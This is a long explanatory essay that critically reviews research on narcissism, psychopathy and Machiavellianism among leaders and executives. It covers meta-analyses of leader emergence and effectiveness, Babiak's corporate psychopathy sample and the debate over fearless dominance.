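Narcissists make a good first impression partly through their appearance and behaviour. According to research that Grijalva and colleagues cite, they tend to dress well, have charming facial expressions, move confidently and make jokes. Strangers take these as signs of attractiveness, competence, warmth and humour.

The good first impression narcissists make does not last. In 1998 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus had small groups of strangers meet for discussions over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists among them as confident, entertaining and physically attractive. By the end, they described the same people as hostile, arrogant and cold. The Paulhus Lab's *self enhancement* page describes overrating oneself, a common habit among narcissists, as a "mixed blessing".

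Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled studies of people who overrate themselves. Others valued these people more than average at first, but not after knowing them for a long time. Those who specifically overrated their competence came across as forceful but cold. A group may therefore still see a narcissist as forceful after it has stopped liking him.

*The Leader Ship was destined to sink* distinguishes two ways in which narcissists gain a following: dominance, which relies on intimidation, and prestige, which relies on respect. Both help them emerge as leaders. Their leadership weakens over time, probably because they remain dominant but lose others' respect.

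If this is right, narcissists' advantage depends on how well the people choosing a leader know the candidates. An interview panel may meet an applicant for only an hour. Members of a parliamentary party electing their own leader may have worked with the candidates for twenty years, so they should be harder to charm.

### The pooled evidence on emergence

The corrected correlation of .16 between narcissism and emerging as a leader in Grijalva's meta-analysis is fairly robust. The correlations varied no more between samples than chance would produce, and three different narcissism questionnaires gave similar averages (.13 to .16). Published studies averaged .17 and unpublished ones .14, so journals' preference for positive results cannot explain much of the correlation.

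Grijalva and colleagues also divided the samples by how long the raters had known the person. The correlation was .18 for acquaintances of less than a week (13 samples, 2,283 people) and .09 for longer ones (5 samples, 848 people). A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven if length of acquaintance made no difference, so it is weak evidence on its own. The studies that followed groups over time make it more convincing. When a study included several discussions, the researchers used only the first, so the overall correlation of .16 mostly describes first impressions.

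These correlations measure narcissists' advantage over their contemporaries, so if everyone became more narcissistic, leaders would too, even if the correlations stayed the same. Some psychologists have argued that there is a "narcissism epidemic" among the young. But *How team leader narcissism influences team task performance* cites more recent studies in which narcissism among young people held steady or fell. In one study of American college students from 1982 to 2016, narcissism declined after the Great Recession.

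### How much extraversion explains

According to Grijalva and colleagues, extraversion explains the whole link between narcissism and emergence as a leader. When they control for extraversion, the weight of narcissism as a predictor falls from .16 to −.03. But this estimate combines correlations from different groups of people. The correlation between narcissism and extraversion (.55) comes from 42 samples with more than 28,000 people and is well established. The correlation between extraversion and emergence (.33) comes from an earlier meta-analysis by other researchers. A stronger test would measure all three in the same people. Brunell and colleagues did this and found mixed results.

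In the student-union experiment, the link between narcissism and the others' ratings disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the Big Five. Among those five traits, only extraversion had a clear effect. In the shipwreck experiment, extraversion was almost unrelated to the others' ratings (.02), so it cannot explain their choices. Among the managers, adjusting for sociability, which is closely related to extraversion, reduced the weight of narcissism only from .20 to .17.

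Brunell's team also split the students' narcissism scores into exhibitionism, measured with items such as "I will usually show off if I get the chance", and power, measured with items such as "I have a strong will to power". In both student experiments, participants who scored high on power got higher leadership ratings from others, even after adjustment for the Big Five, self-esteem and sex. Exhibitionism made no difference to these ratings. Brunell and colleagues conclude that narcissists emerge as leaders because they pursue power, and that their love of attention contributes little.

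This may be true, but both results only just reached statistical significance. The power part also includes the item "I have a natural talent for influencing people". Someone who really has that talent would agree with the statement and tend to be picked as a leader, even if they weren't especially narcissistic.

Extraversion is therefore probably the main reason strangers pick narcissists as leaders, though perhaps not the only one. Selecting for extraversion alone would still put many narcissists in charge. If an organisation chose the most outgoing tenth of its staff as managers, regardless of their other qualities, the new managers would be almost a standard deviation more narcissistic than average.

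### How well narcissists lead

Grijalva and colleagues found almost no relation between narcissism and leadership effectiveness. The corrected correlation was .03, from 26 samples with 4,191 people. For this analysis, they used only studies of people with jobs. They had expected narcissists to be worse leaders, because narcissists' relationships tend to deteriorate.

The result depended on who judged the leader.

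| Who rated the leader | Samples | People | Corrected correlation with narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 11 | 1,941 | .29 |
| Subordinates | 10 | 1,697 | .12 |
| Superiors | 19 | 3,390 | .04 |
| Colleagues | 8 | 1,523 | .02 |

Narcissists rate their own leadership much more highly than the people around them do. The differences between the ratings from subordinates, superiors and colleagues are small enough to be due to chance. A company that asks managers to assess themselves before it decides on promotions therefore gives narcissists an advantage that their superiors' ratings do not support.

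The finding that narcissism makes no difference to leadership rests largely on one commercial test, so the average of .03 is less solid than one would expect from 26 samples. Nineteen of the samples used the Bold scale from the Hogan Development Survey, which gave a slightly positive correlation (.06). Six used the NPI and gave a slightly negative one (−.09), although with only 601 people the difference may again be due to chance. Most of the Bold data came from Hogan Assessment Systems, which publishes the scale and employed one of the meta-analysis's authors.

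The samples also contain only people who still held their posts. If the worst narcissistic managers had already lost their jobs, those who remained would look better than narcissistic managers in general. The Center for Creative Leadership, an American research and training organisation, has found that managers' careers often fail because of bullying, arrogance, betrayal of trust or excessive ambition. These sound much like narcissism, although the researchers did not measure it. Grijalva's team checked for a similar problem and found that narcissism scores varied nearly as much among the leaders as among people who take the Bold test in general. Companies are therefore unlikely to have removed most of their very narcissistic managers, but they could have removed a few.

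An average near zero can also conceal effects in opposite directions. By the meta-analysis's estimate, the true correlation is below −.14 in about a tenth of settings and above .21 in another tenth. This may be partly because leadership involves several tasks. In one study that Grijalva and colleagues cite, superiors rated narcissistic managers lower on dealing with people but no differently on the technical side of the job. In another, being bold and exciting made narcissistic leaders seem more charismatic, but having visions that did little for anyone else made them seem less so.

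### What ratings can miss

Ratings show what people think of a leader, which can differ from what the leader achieves. In a dissertation on narcissistic leaders, Nevicky (2022) reports that people tend to misjudge these leaders' abilities. Because such leaders are self-absorbed, they inhibit group members from sharing the information needed to make good decisions, and the group performs worse.

Suppose three directors are considering a takeover. One knows that the target company has hidden debts, another that it faces a lawsuit, and the third that its best engineers are about to leave. Each problem alone is tolerable, but together they make the purchase a mistake. A chairman who asks questions will hear about all three and reject the deal, but one who spends the meeting describing his plans for the merged company may hear about none of them. The directors may still leave impressed by his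 confidence, and would rate him highly that afternoon.

In the shipwreck experiment, groups with more narcissistic members ranked the items as well as other groups did, which seems to contradict this. But every student received the same description of the island and the same list of items. A group loses less when someone dominates the discussion if its members have little private information to share. Nevicka's result is therefore more relevant to organisations in which subordinates know things their leader does not, which includes nearly all large ones.

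### A moderate amount of narcissism

Another possible reason for the near-zero average is that leaders do best with a moderate amount of narcissism. A graph of effectiveness against narcissism would then look like an upside-down U, which an ordinary correlation could miss because it measures only how well a straight line fits.

Grijalva and colleagues tested whether the relationship between narcissism and superiors' ratings is curved, using six samples from Hogan with 1,713 working adults in total. They added the square of the narcissism score to the straight-line model that predicts ratings from narcissism, which lets the line bend. The squared term had an average correlation of −.06, and a negative value means that the line bends downwards at both ends. The correlation was negative in all six samples but statistically significant in only two.

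This is a very small effect. If narcissism follows a bell curve and the straight-line part is zero, a correlation of −.06 corresponds to

rating = 0.04 − 0.04 × narcissism²

with both in standard deviations from the mean. A leader of average narcissism would then be at about the 52nd percentile for effectiveness, and one who is two standard deviations more narcissistic at about the 45th. The curve accounts for less than half a percent of the differences in ratings.

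The largest sample, 798 people at a pharmaceutical company, showed almost no curve. The curve looked stronger (−.10) in four samples with extraversion data, and stronger still (−.16) after adjusting for extraversion. But those four samples total only 696 people, so they cannot include the pharmaceutical company, and part of the apparent strengthening comes from leaving out that sample, the least curved of all.

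Grijalva's team suggest that the curve arises because mild narcissism appears mostly as healthy self-confidence, with arrogance emerging only at higher levels. The Bold scale gives some support for this. People who agreed with a commonly endorsed item, "I have an interesting mind", tended to get better ratings, while those who agreed with a less common one, "No one ever got ahead by being modest", tended to get worse ratings. Across the scale's 14 items, rarer answers generally went with poorer ratings in the three samples with suitable data (correlations of −.24, −.56 and −.26). With so few items, only the −.56 correlation is large enough to be unlikely as a chance result.

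The University of Illinois' *Narcissism* press release said that a moderate amount of narcissism "can go a long way", which is more than these figures support. But a later experiment, *Narcissistic Leaders–Promise or Peril?*, compared people's reactions to leadership behaviour typical of low, medium and high narcissism. Participants rated the least narcissistic behaviour as the most effective and the most narcissistic as the least effective, with the medium kind in between, regardless of the situation. The differences were large, but they concern behaviour that the researchers had chosen to represent each level. A real manager with little narcissism may be considerate, as in such an experiment, but also too unsure of herself to take charge.

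Neither study covers extreme narcissists. The managers in the Hogan samples averaged about 7.6 out of 14 on the Bold scale, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so a perfect score is only about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The scale cannot distinguish a very vain manager from someone far more narcissistic.

### Harm to subordinates

In this area, narcissism correlates most strongly with destructive leadership, which includes repeatedly bullying and humiliating subordinates. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership (2025)*, a pair of meta-analyses from Virginia Tech, found a correlation of .44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership across 24 samples totaling 5,498 people. If both follow a bell curve, about 65% of leaders who are more narcissistic than the median are also more destructive than the median.

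Some of this is probably an artefact of who did the rating. Correlations were higher in studies where the same followers rated both how narcissistic their leader was and how badly the leader behaved. People who dislike someone tend to rate that person badly on everything, which psychologists call a halo error. Suppose followers' dislike of their boss correlates .5 with their ratings of his narcissism and .5 with their ratings of how badly he behaves. That would produce a correlation of .25 (.5 × .5) between the two ratings even if narcissism and bad behaviour were unrelated.

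The same research found a correlation of .13 between followers' own narcissism and destructive leadership. A follower's report of a bad boss depends partly on the follower, since narcissistic followers may take offence more easily or may provoke their leaders.

The .44 correlation seems to conflict with Grijalva's result that subordinates rate narcissistic leaders as slightly more effective than others (.12). One likely reason is that the leaders in Grijalva's data filled in the narcissism questionnaires themselves, so a subordinate's dislike could not affect the narcissism score. Subordinates may also suffer under a boss they consider effective. The true correlation between narcissism and destructive conduct is probably positive but below .44. Studies that combine leaders' own questionnaire scores with records of complaints or resignations could estimate it better.

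### Chief executives

The management researchers Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick estimated chief executives' narcissism from indirect signs such as photographs in annual reports and relative pay. They reasoned that chief executives have some influence over both and that narcissists will use it. Other researchers have written short biographies of chief executives and asked students to rate how narcissistic the executives seemed.

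Each of these signs can have a cause other than narcissism. A design agency may have chosen the photograph. A large pay gap may mean that the board had to outbid a rival company for its chief executive, or that the second-in-command is new. Combining several signs reduces the effect of a coincidence in any one of them, but doesn't help when they all share the same innocent cause. A founder who has run a company for thirty years may have both the largest picture and by far the largest salary without being unusually vain.

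Grijalva and colleagues suspected that these measures were biased and expected them to give stronger results than questionnaires. But in six samples that used them, with 1,402 leaders, narcissism had a correlation of .00 with effectiveness. Either the suspected bias is small or the measures are too crude to detect a relation.

Narcissistic chief executives can have large effects on individual companies even if the average effect is zero. Brunell and colleagues cite work by Chatterjee and Hambrick that links narcissism in chief executives to volatile, risky decisions and volatile performance. Suppose one company earns a return of 5% every year, while another, run by a narcissist, alternates between a gain of 25% and a loss of 15%. Both average 5%, so narcissism would be uncorrelated with average return. But the narcissist's company is far more likely to have either the best or the worst year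 in its industry. Narcissists would therefore be overrepresented both in magazine profiles of the year's most successful executives and in accounts of famous bankruptcies.

Narcissistic chief executives may also be bad for the managers directly below them. Grijalva's team describe a study of Major League Baseball chief executives in which the more narcissistic ones were less likely to reward people fairly for their work. Their organisations lost more managers, partly as a result.

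Braun (2017), in *Leader Narcissism and Outcomes in Organizations*, reviewed 45 articles on narcissistic leaders and found conflicting results both within and across the levels of individual relationships, teams and whole organisations. Braun suggests that the same leader could get on badly with employees but persuade investors to put money into the company. If so, a chief executive's standing with the people who can dismiss him may have little to do with how he treats his staff.

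### Getting to the top of a company

Charm at a first meeting can't fully explain promotion inside a company, where candidates have often known their superiors for years. Charles O'Reilly and Jeffrey Pfeffer, who study power in organisations, propose that narcissists rise through office politics because they have the motive, the means and the opportunity. Dolan (2021), in *New study sheds light on why narcissists are so successful at attaining leadership positions*, describes their survey of 699 people. Narcissistic respondents were more likely to see their organisation as political (opportunity), were more willing to take part in the politics (motive) and rated themselves as better at it (means). They also tended to hold higher positions.

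Pfeffer has long argued that people gain power in organisations by being willing to break norms, and the survey is consistent with this. But the evidence for the "means" is weak, because claiming special abilities is part of being a narcissist, and one of the statements that narcissists endorsed was "I am particularly good at sensing the motivations and hidden agendas of others". Their higher rank is harder to dismiss as boasting, though a promotion can also make people think more highly of themselves.

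If O'Reilly and Pfeffer are right, narcissists could keep their advantage even after colleagues stop liking them. A narcissist may still beat those colleagues to a promotion by taking credit for their work or winning over the director who makes the decision. The correlation between narcissism and leader emergence among people who have known each other for more than a week (.09) would then understate narcissists' chances of becoming leaders at work, because it depends on colleagues' opinions, and colleagues seldom choose their own boss.

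Paola Rovelli and Camilla Curnis studied careers more directly by looking at how quickly Italian chief executives had reached the post. The more narcissistic ones had got there faster. This is consistent with narcissism helping people to rise, but the study included only people who had succeeded. Suppose five of 100 narcissistic managers become chief executive at 40 and the rest are dismissed, while ten of 100 modest managers become chief executive at 50. A study of those 15 chief executives would show narcissists rising ten years sooner, even though narcissistic managers were half as likely to get the job.

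## Psychopathy and Machiavellianism among managers and executives

People with psychopathic traits become leaders about as often as anyone else, or very slightly more often. The popular claim that executives are several times more likely than other people to be psychopaths rests largely on one sample of 203 managers and professionals, eight of whom scored above the usual cut-off. Machiavellians may be somewhat more common at higher ranks, but researchers have mostly tested people who already held those ranks, so it is unclear whether the trait helped them rise.

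### From a remark to a statistic

In August 2002 Robert Hare, who developed the Psychopathy Checklist, gave a talk to the Canadian Police Association in Newfoundland. Answering a question, he said that not all psychopaths are in prison and that some are in the boardroom, but he gave no figure. The questioner was a reporter, and within days his story about the remark had spread to media in other countries. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, describe the answer as casual.

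The remark was based on a theory that some features of psychopathy look from the outside like the qualities companies want in a leader. Hare and Paul Babiak, a psychologist who advises companies on management, held this theory. Palmen (2021), in *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader*, notes that journalists and researchers often call fraudulent executives "corporate psychopaths".

O'Boyle and colleagues cite Babiak and Hare's 2006 book *Snakes in Suits* for the estimate that 3.5% of top executives score very high on standard measures of psychopathy. In 2010, Babiak, Hare and Craig Neumann published an article in which the share was 3.9% of their sample. The book and the article may draw on some of the same consulting work, in which case they should not count as two separate findings.

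Other early evidence was weaker. According to The Psychologist, one study found that a small group of executives outscored psychiatric patients and offenders on some scales, but these measured traits such as narcissism rather than psychopathy itself. Another found more psychopathic traits among commerce students than among other undergraduates, but no more psychopathic behaviour.

### Eight people out of 203

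Babiak collected his data while working as a consultant to seven companies in the United States, the smallest with 150 employees and the largest with more than 40,000. The companies had picked the 203 participants for management development programmes, which prepare staff for more senior jobs. He interviewed each of them, talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and read their personnel files. This gave him far more information than a questionnaire would have. He and the companies agreed that nobody there would learn exactly what he was studying or what he found.

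Most participants had hardly any psychopathic traits. Four in five scored between 0 and 3 out of 40, and the average was 3.6, compared with about 22 for male offenders. But nine people (4.4%) scored 25 or more, and eight of them (3.9% of the sample) reached 30, the usual research cut-off. Those nine accounted for more than a third of all the points in the sample.

No one had tested a large sample of the general public with the full checklist, so Babiak and colleagues used a community sample that had taken a shorter version. The shorter version is scored out of 24 and the full checklist out of 40, so they multiplied their own participants' scores by 24/40.

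| | Corporate sample | Community sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 24) | 2.17 | 2.67 |
| 13 or more ("possible" psychopathy) | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 18 or more (equivalent to 30 on the full checklist) | 3% | 0.2% |

The average participant was slightly less psychopathic than the average member of the public, but very high scorers were about five times as common among participants at the lower cut-off and about fifteen times as common at the higher one. Comparing 3.9% with an assumed rate of 1% in the general population instead gives a multiple of about four.

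The multiple of fifteen is especially fragile because 0.2% of a sample of 500 people is one person, and finding a second would halve the multiple. Dividing 3.9% by a baseline of 0.16% would give roughly the "twenty-five times" that the Garden of Forking Paths essay reports. The 3% in the table is also odd, because a score of 30 converts to exactly 18, so the share should still be 3.9%. Babiak and colleagues do not explain the difference.

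Even in a random sample, eight people out of 203 would be consistent with a true share of about 2% to 8%. The scoring may also have lifted some people above the cutoff of 30. Two of the checklist's 20 items concern breaking the terms of a conditional release and committing many kinds of crime. Babiak left these out because they did not apply to the participants, and scaled up the other 18 items to a total of 40. This is standard procedure, but it assumes people have as much criminality as their other scores would predict. Someone with 27 of the remaining 36 points gets a score of 30. If Babiak had given everyone zero on both items, only three of the 203, or 1.5%, would have reached 30.

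Babiak did all the scoring, although he discussed some of the scores with Hare. He had heard what people's bosses and colleagues thought of them, and a bad reputation could have influenced his judgment on every item. Scores on the items were closely correlated, with an average correlation of .59. Babiak and colleagues take this as a sign of consistent measurement, but scoring every item from a single overall impression of each person would produce the same result.

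### Rank and reputation in the same companies

This sample can't be used to estimate how many chief executives are psychopaths. Only 21 of the 203 people were chief executives, presidents or heads of a division, and 45 managed nobody. Babiak and colleagues give the ranks of seven of the nine high scorers: two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one person in another management post. Even if none of the 21 people at the top scored high, the true share at their level could be as much as 13%. The companies were also not selected at random, since they had hired Babiak and trusted him enough to open their files.

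Psychopathy was unrelated to rank in the sample. The correlation was .02, or −.05 without three managers whose posts did not fit the main hierarchy. High scorers were also no more likely than others to be considered "high potential" by their company. The Psychologist nevertheless says the study found that high scorers tended to hold higher positions. Babiak and colleagues may have encouraged this reading by writing that most of the nine high scorers held high-ranking executive posts, which is true only if ordinary managers and supervisors count as high-ranking. At least four of the nine were directors or above, compared with 113 of all 203 participants.

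Still, psychopathy did no visible harm to people's careers, which is surprising given what others thought of their work. In anonymous ratings collected by the companies, people who worked with high scorers rated them better on communication (.33), strategic thinking (.30) and creativity (.27), but much worse on managing people (−.49) and being team players (−.71). Their bosses also gave them poorer appraisals (−.41). Since companies normally base promotions on appraisals, one would expect high scorers to be stuck at lower ranks.

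Babiak and colleagues think that charm made up for poor work. Executives often rely on gut feeling to spot future leaders, and may mistake grandiosity for self-confidence or unrealistic goals for vision. During the study, the companies dismissed two participants for poor performance, and neither had scored high on psychopathy. The companies put two high scorers on probation, and both men took legal action against their employers. These are only four cases, but they fit the idea that psychopathic employees are hard to remove.

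The way the companies chose participants could also explain part of this pattern, as another case of Berkson's paradox. Suppose a company sends people for training if they either perform well or present themselves well. Anyone on the programme who performs badly must then present well, because staff who do both badly are not sent. Psychopathic employees with poor appraisals and no charm would never have entered Babiak's sample, so those with poor appraisals who did enter it would seem unusually good at using charm to make up for their failings.

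### Ninety-two samples

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders, but slightly less effective once they led. They were also moderately less likely to practise "transformational" leadership, which means inspiring followers with a vision and attending to their individual needs.

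The link between psychopathy and emerging as a leader is very small. If the correlation is .07, about 52% of people who are more psychopathic than the median will also be above the median in emerging as leaders. Judge, Bono and colleagues (2002), in *Personality and leadership*, found much larger correlations between leadership and some Big Five traits, such as extraversion (.31) and conscientiousness (.28). Extraversion therefore accounts for about twenty times as much of the variation in leadership as psychopathy does (.31² against .07²). Agreeable people also had a slight advantage (.08). This can be true alongside the result for psychopathy, although the two seem to conflict, because both correlations are so weak and Judge's figures combine becoming a leader with leading well.

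The relationship between psychopathy and becoming a leader differs between men and women, which the average conceals. Peter Harms told Medical Xpress (2018) that people tolerate more aggressive behaviour from men because they consider it typical of men, and more readily punish women who behave the same way. A pooled correlation can therefore mislead about both sexes. If psychopathy correlated .10 with becoming a leader among men and −.05 among women, and four-fifths of the people studied were men, the average would be .07. That would understate the advantage for men and have the wrong sign for women.

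Analysing men and women together can also produce a correlation between psychopathy and leadership that exists in neither sex, because men score higher on psychopathy and hold more leadership posts. If being male correlates .24 with psychopathy and .15 with becoming a leader, sex differences alone would produce a correlation of nearly .04 (.24 × .15), about half of the .07 between psychopathy and becoming a leader. Analysing men alone avoids this problem and is also more relevant to the many organisations whose senior ranks are mostly male.

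Landay and colleagues also found small but consistent curves in the relation between psychopathy and leadership. Medical Brief suggests that moderate psychopathic tendencies may help leaders make tough decisions, but that beyond a certain point an assertive boss becomes a bully.

*Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* tested this idea against two others in samples of 178 and 668 pairs of leaders and subordinates. One was that another quality in the leader determines whether psychopathy helps or harms. The other was that psychopathy consists of several traits with different effects. The paper found little support for a curve, but it did find that the traits had different effects. If this is right, an employer can learn little from a moderate total score, because a bold person and a callous one can have the same total.

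### An exaggerated fear and a failure to screen

Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite, and the research team concluded that the concern "may be overblown". Going Concern, a trade blog for accountants, nevertheless introduced the paper under the headline *Science Has Finally Figured Out Why So Many Big 4 Partners Are Psychopaths*.

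Landay and Harms write in a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations do not screen out men with psychopathic tendencies at all. They call this "a real concern" because corporate and political leaders have so much power.

The two verdicts are compatible. If 1% of people are psychopaths and selection ignores psychopathy, about five of the chief executives of the 500 largest companies will be psychopaths. With a correlation of .07 and one place for every 1,000 people, there will be about ten. Either way, nearly all chief executives are not psychopaths. But a board that checked candidates properly would hope for a number close to zero, and a callous person can harm far more people as a chief executive than as a clerk.

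Some selection methods may favour such candidates. Many large employers use assessment centres, where observers rate applicants in exercises such as mock meetings. Kennedy (2016), in *The Dark Side of Getting Ahead*, found that these ratings rose with dark traits across the whole scale, although the traits had a curved relation to job performance. Among candidates high in dark traits, those who did better at the assessment centre got on worse with people at work. The exercises seem to reward ambition without revealing the damage that such people do to working relationships. If so, more exercises of the same kind would not help, and employers would learn more from people who used to work for the candidate.

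### Job performance and misconduct

If Machiavellians are as patient as theorists assume, they should do less obvious damage to their own careers than psychopaths. O'Boyle and colleagues looked for such differences in studies from 1951 to 2011, covering 245 samples and 43,907 people. They correlated each trait with job performance and with counterproductive work behaviour, which includes theft, sabotage and bullying. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error.

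| Trait | Job performance | Misconduct at work |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.07 | .25 |
| Narcissism | −.03 | .43 |
| Psychopathy | −.10 | .07 |

Machiavellians misbehaved more than other people in nearly all settings. At a correlation of .25, about 58% of people above the median in Machiavellianism are also above the median in misconduct. Machiavellians' work was only slightly worse than other people's, and in some settings it may have been no worse. A company that judges people on performance alone will therefore do little to keep Machiavellians out. If it promoted the best-performing tenth of its staff, the promoted group's average Machiavellianism would be only 0.12 standard deviations below the workforce average.

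The correlation of .07 between psychopathy and misconduct is strangely low, since antisocial conduct is part of most definitions of the trait. The samples probably explain some of this, since 60 of the 146 that concerned performance or misconduct came from law enforcement and only 11 from management. Police forces try to reject dangerous applicants, and applicants have good reason to answer a personality test carefully. Psychopathy scores varied less in these samples than in the group used to standardise the main test, although that group included many clinical patients. Adjusting for the smaller spread would raise the correlation only to about .09, so something else must be involved, perhaps dishonest answers or unrecorded misconduct.

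O'Boyle and colleagues also found that in jobs with authority over others, psychopathy was less strongly linked to misconduct and narcissists did worse work. Authority made no clear difference for Machiavellianism. One explanation for the psychopathy result is that those who reach positions of authority are the ones who can control or hide their behaviour. But these jobs included police and prison officers as well as managers, and O'Boyle and colleagues warn that a few additional studies could change the result.

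A newer meta-analysis covers psychopathy in more depth, pooling results published between 2008 and 2024 from 166 samples with 49,350 people. PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* reports that it supports the older finding that psychopathic employees do worse work. Neither meta-analysis gives much reason to think that psychopaths rise through merit.

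Machiavellians' success seems to depend more on where they work. In research that O'Boyle and colleagues review, Machiavellians did relatively well in loosely organised workplaces but lost this advantage as rules and structure increased. A salesman who sets his own prices has more room to manipulate people than one who follows a fixed price list. Senior managers usually have more discretion than their staff, so a Machiavellian who gets through the lower ranks may find the higher ones easier.

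Machiavellians also differ in what they want. Some researchers found that those who cared most about keeping power within an organisation were more conscientious than others and less prone to most kinds of misconduct. They have the most to lose from being caught. An employer who looks for Machiavellians in disciplinary records may therefore find the careless ones and miss those who care most about power.

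### Comparing people at different ranks

A research team in Germany and Hungary examined whether Machiavellians reach higher positions, which the results on performance and misconduct do not directly show. The team compared people at different levels, from employees without a leadership post to heads and founders of companies.

The team first surveyed 137 working people in Germany, who described themselves in questionnaires handed out at entrepreneurship events, in airport fast lanes, on golf courses, in expensive cafés and at some companies. People of higher rank scored higher on both narcissism and Machiavellianism. But most of the Machiavellianism items, such as "For me, it is an incentive to attain a position of esteem", were about status and influence. An ambitious person could agree with that without manipulating anyone, so the Machiavellianism result may only mean that senior people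 are ambitious.

The second survey, of 333 Hungarian workers, used the Short Dark Triad. Narcissism and Machiavellianism again rose with rank. Psychopathy did not, although company founders scored higher on it than other people. Among the 81 leaders in the sample, only narcissism still rose clearly with rank, with a correlation of .25. The correlation for Machiavellianism was .09, too weak in so small a group to show whether Machiavellians keep an advantage after their first promotion.

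For the third survey, the team asked 264 subordinates to rate 91 leaders. This time, higher-ranking leaders scored higher on Machiavellianism and psychopathy but not on narcissism. The results may have changed because subordinates did the rating. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the leaders' self-ratings (.45 for narcissism, .34 for Machiavellianism and .26 for psychopathy). Employees often see a senior boss's decisions without hearing the reasons for them, and may suspect calculation or coldness where a closer colleague would not.

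Machiavellianism was the only trait that rose with rank in all three surveys, though in the first it was hard to distinguish from ambition. Sex differences may explain some of the pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that the role of sex is unclear.

To find out whether the traits or the rank came first, the researchers also asked participants in the German survey to describe themselves as they had been five years earlier. These answers had the same relation to present rank as the participants' descriptions of their current selves. This is weak evidence that the traits came first, because people tend to remember their past selves as similar to their present ones, and some participants had already held their posts for much longer than five years. Other psychologists have found that dark traits increase in people who see their workplace as competitive, so part of the difference between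 ranks could develop as people are promoted.

Comparing ranks can also miss selection that has taken place. Suppose a company has 100 callous managers and 900 others, and promotes 20% of the callous ones and 10% of the rest to director. It now has 20 callous directors and 90 others. If half the callous directors then lose their jobs, 10 remain in a group of 100, and callous people make up about a tenth of both ranks. Babiak's correlation of .02 between psychopathy and rank could arise in the same way, if callous people are promoted faster than others but also lose their jobs more often. Only a follow-up study that recorded both departures and promotions could detect this.

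## The successful psychopath and the dispute over fearless dominance

Total psychopathy scores barely predict who becomes a leader, but the total can hide opposite effects of its components. Fearless dominance, which combines social boldness, calm under stress and willingness to take risks, looks like the most useful component for a leader. Historians rate bolder American presidents somewhat more highly. Psychologists disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy at all, so it is unclear whether we can learn anything about callous people from the success of bold ones.

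### Cleckley's patients

In 1941, the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published *The Mask of Sanity*, the classic clinical account of psychopathy. The psychopaths he described were charming, intelligent and free of nervousness, but also untruthful, remorseless, incapable of love and unable to follow any life plan. Yet *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues, 2012) points out that Cleckley also wrote of psychopaths whose business or professional careers were "truly successful when measured by financial reward". The psychologist David Lykken later called psychopaths and heroes "twigs from the same branch", because he thought a fearless child could become either. He speculated that Winston Churchill and Lyndon Johnson had some psychopathic features.

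Psychologists explain such careers in three ways. The successful psychopath may have a milder version of the same condition. He may be as psychopathic as a criminal but have enough self-control, intelligence or social skill to hold the traits in check. Or he may have a different mixture of traits, with more boldness and less impulsivity.

Suppose an accountant could steal from a client. If he is mildly psychopathic, the idea tempts him only a little. If he is strongly psychopathic but restrained, he wants the money and waits until nobody will notice. If he has a bolder mixture of psychopathic traits, he may never steal, and he won the client because of his nerve. The restrained psychopath would be the most dangerous of the three if he became head of the firm, because he would be as callous as any prisoner and would face fewer checks.

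Some evidence counts against the milder version. *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* (Miller and Lynam, 2011) describes a study in which psychologists and lawyers rated the personalities of successful psychopaths. They rated these people as more conscientious than criminal psychopaths but still strongly antagonistic, for example dishonest and hard-hearted.

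Other findings fit the idea of restraint. Igor Pavlić and Janko Međedović in Belgrade linked psychopathic traits to success at work in people who were not impulsive (Sharafdin, 2019, *Psychopathy might facilitate workplace success according to new psychology research*). Psychologists at the University of Bonn found that people with psychopathic traits could be helpful colleagues if they had strong social skills (Medical Xpress, 2017, *Top professional performance through psychopathy*). But these results could also support the "different mixture" account. A psychopath who is not impulsive has a different mixture of traits if impulsivity is part of psychopathy, and the same traits under better control if it is not.

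Much also depends on what counts as success. The possibilities raised in *The Psychologist* are doing well in several areas of life, doing well in one, or merely avoiding arrest. *Successful Psychopathy*, a review of the field, reports minimal rigorous evidence so far that psychopathic traits bring success.

### From two factors to three dimensions

Research on boldness relies heavily on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, an eight-scale questionnaire that Scott Lilienfeld and a colleague developed in the 1990s. Three of the scales (social influence, fearlessness and stress immunity) make up fearless dominance. Four others, which measure egocentric manipulation, rebelliousness, blaming other people and failing to plan, make up self-centred impulsivity. *Evaluating the Structure of Psychopathic Personality Traits*, which pooled data on more than 18,000 people, generally supported this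 division, although some earlier studies had not.

The eighth scale, coldheartedness, belongs to neither factor, and researchers often leave it out. Findings about the two factors can therefore miss the trait that is arguably most relevant to the dangers of giving someone power.

In 2009 Christopher Patrick and two colleagues proposed a triarchic (three-part) model of psychopathy that treats callousness as a separate dimension. *Dissociable Effects of Psychopathic Traits on Executive Functioning* summarises the three dimensions. Boldness includes self-confidence, persuasiveness and resilience to stress. Meanness includes lack of empathy, exploiting others and gaining power through cruelty. Disinhibition includes poor impulse control, irresponsibility and lack of foresight. Boldness is similar to fearless dominance, and scores on the two correlate at .74.

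All three dimensions are disputed. Lilienfeld (2014) notes that some scholars deny that boldness matters to psychopathy, while others regard disinhibition as a consequence of psychopathy rather than part of it. Cleckley himself thought the typical psychopath was not especially mean.

### Boldness in the White House

To test whether boldness helps leaders, Lilienfeld and his co-workers studied the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. They used data that Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer had collected from 121 biographers, journalists and scholars. Each expert filled in a long personality questionnaire about one or more presidents, describing them as they were in the five years before taking office. This produced 177 sets of ratings, about four per president, though six presidents had only one rater.

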